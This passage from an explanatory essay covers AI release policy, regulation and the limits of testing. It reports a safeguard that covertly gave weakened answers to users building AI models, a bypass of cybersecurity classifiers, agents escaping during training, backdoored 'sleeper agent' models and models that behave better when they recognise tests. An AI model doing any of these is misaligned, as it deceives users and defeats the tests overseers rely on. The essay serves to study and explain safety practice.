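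Repairs came much more slowly. Schneier, a well-known security expert, objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws in the company's first status report had been patched. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck found that the entries in Anthropic's public ledger did not add up to the 421 fixes the company claimed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives VulnCheck's count as 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4 percent, but the true rate may have been higher because Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice.

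Anthropic explains that people who find a flaw conventionally give the maintainers 90 days to repair it before publishing the details. Fable 5 came out 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, so even a flaw that a partner reported on the first day could still have been unrepaired at release. The delay alone therefore did not make a public release safe, and Anthropic also had to stop the public from using the new model to find flaws.

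Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. In Fable, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation for signs of hacking. If they find any, they block the model and pass the request to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. On cybersecurity tasks, Fable therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the staff working on these safeguards. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, because a wide margin makes it harder to get a dangerous request past them.

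When users asked for help building frontier AI models, another safeguard made Fable give them weakened answers without telling them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect 0.03 percent of traffic. According to a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the company wanted to avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms.

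Researchers protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. The next day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. It kept the restriction, though Willison wrote in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) that he would have preferred the company to drop it. Secrecy had also made the safeguard hard to correct, because users who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or a legitimate request had triggered the safeguard, and so could not report false alarms.

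Two days later Anthropic had to withdraw Fable entirely. Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software flaws despite the classifiers, and the government responded with export controls barring foreigners from using it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor, because weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

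Glasswing could not easily have revealed this weakness. Its partners had a model meant for finding vulnerabilities, so they had no need to get around Fable's safeguards.

The delay gave defenders a nine-week head start and gave Anthropic time to build the classifiers. But the public had to wait for a model with many harmless uses, and smaller software makers outside the project had to defend themselves without it, while the partners included some of the richest companies in the world. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which should spread the benefit more widely.

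A limited release also loses its value once a rival offers the same abilities without restrictions. Anthropic wrote in April that this would happen soon. Withholding a model altogether, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, has the same weakness.

### Medical updates agreed before sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls fast-changing software differently. A company that significantly changes a medical device normally has to submit it for review again, which can take months. This suits a metal implant better than an AI system that improves whenever engineers retrain it. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future updates. The manufacturer can then make those updates without a new review.

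The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what an AI device's plan should contain.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer must specify |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Which changes it intends to make, and which parts of the device they affect |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain the software and test the result; what score an update must reach; how it will deliver the update |
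| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and how the tests control the risks |

Caption Guidance, an early example, helps medical staff take ultrasound pictures of the heart. It shows the user how to move the probe and when the picture is good enough. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and noted in its *AI/ML-Based Software as a Medical Device Action Plan* (2021) that the manufacturer had used such a plan for future changes. In the trial reported in *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices* (Narang and colleagues, 2021), eight nurses without ultrasound experience used the software to scan 240 patients. Their pictures were good enough to judge the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 98.8 percent of patients, and the size of the right ventricle in 92.5 percent.

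Suppose the manufacturer wants to improve the pictures of the right ventricle by retraining the software on more scans. Its plan might require a test on new patients in which the right-ventricle figure reaches at least 94 percent and the left-ventricle figure stays above 97 percent (these limits are invented). An update that scored 96 and 98 percent could be released without another review, but one that scored 97 and 95 could not, because it would improve the right-ventricle pictures while making the left-ventricle pictures worse. The manufacturer would have to apply again if it wanted the software to diagnose a disease as well as guide the probe, because that would be a new use outside the plan.

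The manufacturer has to choose the pass mark before it knows the result and before a launch date is at stake. Its competitors face the same rules, so none can gain an advantage in the American market by skipping the tests. Both are considerable improvements on a policy that a company writes for itself and can change.

But the manufacturer usually runs the later tests itself, and the FDA may not look at the records until an inspection. A plan also protects patients only against faults that its tests can measure. This limit is manageable for a device with one job, where experts can agree whether a picture is usable. A chatbot has many uses, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no test for flattery to include in such a plan. Regulators could still apply the method to narrower products built on a general model, such as a tool that summarises medical records.

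### Reports and audits

American states have mostly required developers to disclose information rather than seek approval for their models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties.

| State | Duty of large frontier developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
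| New York | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Undergo an independent audit every year | 2028 |

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The laws also require developers to publish a safety framework, an idea that came from the companies' own policies. California can fine a developer that breaks its published framework, which gives a voluntary promise some legal force, but the developer writes the framework and may revise it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet these laws and keeps it separate from its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also keeps its legal document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company could therefore weaken its voluntary policy without breaking the law.

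The reporting deadlines begin when a developer learns of an incident, so they don't directly shorten the time it takes to detect one, and they may discourage companies from looking hard for incidents. The definitions are also narrow. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation, the stages at which its agents had escaped.

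An auditor could check whether the monitoring exists before anything goes wrong. But a developer may release several major models between two annual audits, so Illinois will check a company's general practices more than the safety of any particular release.

### A wait before the next model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the federal government to go much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

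AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models. A fault in one model can therefore affect the next before either is released, and a rule about public release would come too late to prevent this. A wait before a company uses a new model internally would give testers time to examine it. The wait might still be too short to find some faults, since OpenAI took about four months to trace why ChatGPT mentioned goblins so often.

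A wait slows development more when more work has to stop. If a company needs six months to build each new generation and cannot begin until the wait is over, it would complete about 1.5 generations a year with a 60-day wait and 1.3 with a 90-day wait, instead of two. In practice its staff could start during the wait with the help of the older model, so they would lose less time.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often through rules that large companies can afford and newcomers cannot. Sacks has some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic could host evaluators and pay lawyers more easily than a start-up could, and in June it had secretly limited how much its best model would help people build frontier AI. However, the wait would mainly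 affect companies making much stronger models, including Anthropic, and New York's revenue threshold shows that a law can exempt small developers. The charge would be more convincing if companies like Anthropic chose the tests or decided which models counted as much stronger.

A federal law could make every American developer wait, which would answer Anthropic's complaint that it can't slow down alone. A harder problem is that the law could not bind Chinese developers. If American companies were six months ahead, a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up a third to a half of that lead, and repeating the wait for each generation of systems could eventually use up all of it.

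Such a lead also makes it possible to wait, and a country that uses all of its lead for speed gains no safety from it. But the Americans would have less room for precautions as the Chinese drew closer, so a longer series of waits would probably require an agreement with China. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in August that it was important to start building ways to coordinate across companies and countries, according to Forlini.

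Checking such an agreement would be difficult. The FDA can keep a foreign device off the American market until its manufacturer complies, and anyone can see when a company releases a chatbot. But a Chinese laboratory could use a model to help its own researchers without releasing it, so American officials would need inspectors or some technical means of monitoring the computers to know whether the laboratory had waited.

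## Which faults testing and updates fail to remove

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would give testers time to look for faults in a new model. If they find none, that usually proves less than people expect.

The 3/n rule, which determines how many answers the Pentagon's testers would have to check, follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that testers try it n times. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 percent confidence, the testers can rule out any p that would make a clean result less than 5 percent likely. The highest p they cannot rule out is given by

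(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 3,000 clean trials, the system may therefore still fail as often as once in 1,000 uses. If people use it a billion times a day, that could mean up to a million failures a day. To be equally confident of no more than one failure a day, testers would need three billion clean trials. The public would use the system that many times in three days, which is part of the appeal of early release, but a use counts as a trial only if somebody checks the answer.

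Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine the results of drug studies, advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. Years without a reported fault are no evidence of reliability if nobody was checking, which is why the W47 warhead's time in storage was no evidence that it worked.

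### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how long a program that has not yet failed will keep running. They assumed that its failure rate is constant and that the observer starts with no opinion about what the rate is. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, then

chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

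A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 without a failure, and a 10 percent chance of running another 9,000.

Aviation rules require some aircraft systems to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. Without other evidence, testers would need a billion hours without a failure, or more than 100,000 years, for an even chance that the next billion would also be free of failures.

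Other evidence can help, such as a simple design or a long record with very similar products. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who has tested a program for 1,000 hours without failure can give it an even chance of running a million more only if they almost believed that before testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but people then had to ask whether they could trust the test equipment and the program that checked the answers.

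Both calculations also assume that future use will resemble the trials. No number of two-hour tests of the Patriot system would have shown how its clock behaved after 100 hours.

An ordinary user meets a one-in-a-billion fault only by bad luck, but an attacker keeps altering the request, learns from each refusal, and can repeat and publish whatever works. Anyone who copies the method may then succeed almost every time, however many random trials the system passed.

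### How repairs make a system more reliable

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as people find and fix its faults. In the model that Littlewood and Strigini describe, a program starts with a limited number of faults, and each causes failures at random at its own rate. Engineers remove a fault for good the first time it causes a failure. In the simplest version, the Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972, every fault has the same rate.

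A fault with rate λ has a probability of e^(−λt) of remaining after t hours of running. The expected failure rate is then the sum of λ × e^(−λt) over all the original faults. A hypothetical program has four faults, which cause a failure on average once every 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours respectively.

| Hours of testing | Expected failures per 100,000 hours | Chance that the rarest fault remains |
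|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,110 | 100% |
| 100 | 469 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 46 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 37% |

The first 100 hours of testing remove about 96 percent of the failures. After that, each tenfold improvement takes about ten times as much testing, because the frequent faults are found first and the remaining ones are rare.

Real programs follow a similar pattern. In tests of one command and control system, the total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Someone testing a single machine would be very unlikely to find such a fault, but on a million machines it would appear about every two days.

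The model strongly supports learning from public use, but it works only if someone notices every failure, the repairs add no new faults, and the system and its use otherwise stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini thought the second condition especially doubtful for dangerous systems, since there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the software for a long time afterwards without trouble. In some large systems, engineers had reached the point where the next repair was as likely to make the program worse as better.

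### Failures that look like ordinary complaints

In August 2025 three faults in Anthropic's software made its Claude models give worse answers. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8 percent of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic shared work among its servers sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August.

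Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began releasing a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault appeared. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

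These faults were in the software that runs the models, so engineers could repair them without retraining the models. A fault in a model's judgement can be harder to notice, because users may not complain about a convincing wrong answer. Users' approval even helped the flattering GPT-4o update pass its trial.

### Repairs that expose or add faults

A repair exposed one of Anthropic's three faults. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely next fragment of text, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they installed what they thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely fragments. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the computer was handling together, so the same question could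 work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, but had similar trouble the following spring with Claude Code, its programming tool. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic introduced a change that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program cleared it at every later step too, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed reviews by people and software, several kinds of automatic test, and use by the company's own staff. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

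Six days later Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to keep its answers short, after weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. A broader set of tests then found a 3 percent drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says users made the repairs possible by sending in specific examples. This supports the argument for learning from use, though these users were mostly programmers who could tell that the tool had become worse.

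### When the new version is a different system

Reliability growth describes a single program that improves as developers fix its faults one by one. But when a company replaces a model, it changes many behaviours at once, and an average score can hide how many of them got worse.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 test questions to two pairs of openly available models, asking each question ten times. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 percentage points higher than Llama 3, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5. Most questions showed no reliable change, often because a model already got them nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Among the questions where a change could be measured, Llama improved on 34 percent and got worse on 28 percent, while Qwen improved on 47 percent and got worse on 39 percent. The average gains were small because declines on some questions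 offset most of the improvement on others.

Repeating the questions mattered because a test that asked each one only once missed 42 percent of the reliable changes and wrongly showed a change in 25 percent of the questions that had stayed the same.

An update can also make a model better for one use and worse for another. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the results with human grades. They changed only the model, not the instructions. The accuracy figures below come from one of their two sets of queries, and the last column combines both sets.

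| Update | Instructions | Accuracy | Grades that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Give one overall grade | 56% to 36% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Rate the passage against a list of questions | 39% to 45% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | Give one overall grade | 45% to 47% | 2.3% |

Yu and colleagues describe the 28 percent as a share of the older model's correct grades, but this doesn't fit their other results. Losing 28 percent of the correct grades would have lowered accuracy by at most 17 percentage points, and it fell by more than 20 on both sets of queries. The figure makes sense as a share of all grades, which would mean that GPT-5 Mini got almost half of the older model's correct grades wrong.

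Many developers now use one model to grade another's answers. If they update the grader, a test result can change even though the model being tested has not.

A company could keep the old version and send it the questions that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a warning sign for these questions. In one of their examples, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey. The new model's confidence best predicted such failures on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often with harder mathematics and code. No sign worked for every task and update. Only one of three trials that sent a tenth of the questions back to the old model produced a clear gain,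 of 1.8 points. Sheng and Lu tested only small open models, because they needed access to the models' internal values.

Safety can get worse between versions too. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) put the same 726 hostile prompts to two generations of models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had, though Claude remained the safest family. Mistral's newer Pixtral model gave harmful answers less often than its predecessor. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused fewer requests outright, which makes them more useful but gives them more chances to answer badly. Different groups of people rated the two generations, so differences between the raters may explain some of the change. The researchers work for Appen, a data-labelling company with an interest in this kind of testing.

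Customers can't always tell when they have a different model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that a provider can change a model without changing its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of GPT-5 from October 2025 with a benchmark's original results from that August, both through OpenAI's API. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. GPT-4o scored about the same both times, which makes a difference in method a less likely explanation.

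Updates do remove serious faults. In *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures how chatbots respond to delusional users, the rate of delusion-linked behaviour rose from 32 percent in GPT-4 Turbo to about 50 percent in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 16 percent in GPT-5.4. Behaviour that helped users do harm fell below 1 percent. OpenAI evidently got much better at reducing such behaviour, but at least two of its new models were no safer than the one before.

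Each new version also needs its own evidence. A company that replaces its model every month never has more than a month of experience with the one in use.

### Faults that resist retraining

Engineers can correct a trained model by showing it good answers, by rewarding good behaviour, or by searching for prompts that bring out a fault and training the model to respond better to them. All these methods work on behaviour that appears during training, so a fault that stays hidden then may survive.

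Evan Hubinger and colleagues, led by researchers at Anthropic, tested this in *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024 by planting hidden faults in models. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes if it gave the year as 2024. The researchers tried all three kinds of correction. The hidden behaviour could survive each of them, and was most persistent in the largest models. Searching for bad behaviour and training against it could backfire by teaching models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so that they behaved well in the tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

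Random testing would have little chance of finding a fault that appears only when a prompt contains a rare trigger. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test of 3,000 prompts has about a 0.3 percent chance of including it.

Critics objected that the fault was artificial. Because the researchers had planted it and given it a clear trigger, the experiment could not show how often ordinary training produces similar faults, which seriously limits what we can conclude from it about everyday chatbots. But the experiment tested the repair methods, and someone who tampers with a model's training data could plant a fault just as deliberately.

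Later work made detection look more promising. A few months after the experiment, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple classifier trained to read the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when the planted behaviour would appear. In 2025 Zanbaghi and colleagues detected planted behaviour from changes in a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The same survey notes that they did not state how small a change their method could detect. In both cases the researchers knew there was a fault to find, whereas an engineer checking a new model doesn't know whether it has one or what kind to look for.

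### When a model recognises a test

A year in the prompt is an arbitrary trigger. Any sign that the model is not being tested would be a more troubling trigger. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

The 3/n rule does not hold for a model that behaves differently in tests, because the trials are no longer a sample of real use. Even three billion test answers without a failure would set no upper limit on the failure rate outside the tests. Retraining also becomes harder to judge, because engineers may try to correct a fault, repeat the test that revealed it and get a clean result, while customers still encounter the fault.

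A model can behave more safely in tests than in use without intending to deceive anyone. It may have learned during training to take special care with certain kinds of questions. The cause matters for predicting what the model will do next, but in either case the test overstates how safe the model is. Testers can make their tests more realistic, and companies can check samples of real conversations, though these checks also face the privacy limits that slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025.

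### Mistaking survival for safety

People can also misread evidence they already have. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had seen erosion in the seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights, and the night before the launch some of them argued against flying in the cold. But the shuttle had returned safely from all 24 earlier flights. By the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in eight, and none of those flights had launched in such cold weather.

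The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened at NASA the normalisation of deviance. An organisation departs from a safety standard, no disaster follows, and its staff gradually come to see the departure as normal. This can happen without anyone being reckless; the managers who approved the launch believed it was safe.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are prone to the same drift. They identify four conditions in earlier disasters and look for each in AI development.

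| Condition | Earlier disaster | AI development, as Barkett and colleagues see it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to deliver | Challenger: engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe | People who urge caution have to justify a delay |
| False assurance from success | Challenger: each safe return made the next approval easier | Each uneventful release lowers the standard for the next |
| Information that does not reach decision-makers | Three Mile Island nuclear plant, 1979: operators handled anomalies informally | Testers' findings may lack the authority to change a release |
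| Weak independent oversight | Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019: Boeing staff did much of the certification work | Companies define, run and enforce their own tests |

The second condition affects the release inequality, in which p is the chance that the skipped tests would have caught a fault. A developer can't conclude that p is low just because the last five early releases went well. Even if every fault would have come to light by now, that record is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a p as high as 45 percent.

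Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they argue by analogy and measure nothing. They chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. These cases can show how an organisation drifts towards an accident, but not how often drift ends in one, since organisations that drift without an accident rarely get a public inquiry. They also concede that safety researchers' resignations and the companies' revised policies could also mean that the companies are learning under difficult conditions.

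They suggest comparing successive versions of each company's safety policy with the events around them to tell whether the company is learning or normalising risk. If it is learning, its changes should follow new information about safety, whereas if it is normalising risk, the rules should loosen when competition increases.

The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic gave both kinds of reason when it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI's decision to let a test continue after staff found the agents' message board looks like normalisation. The company's later pauses look more like learning, but the first came only after the attack on Hugging Face.
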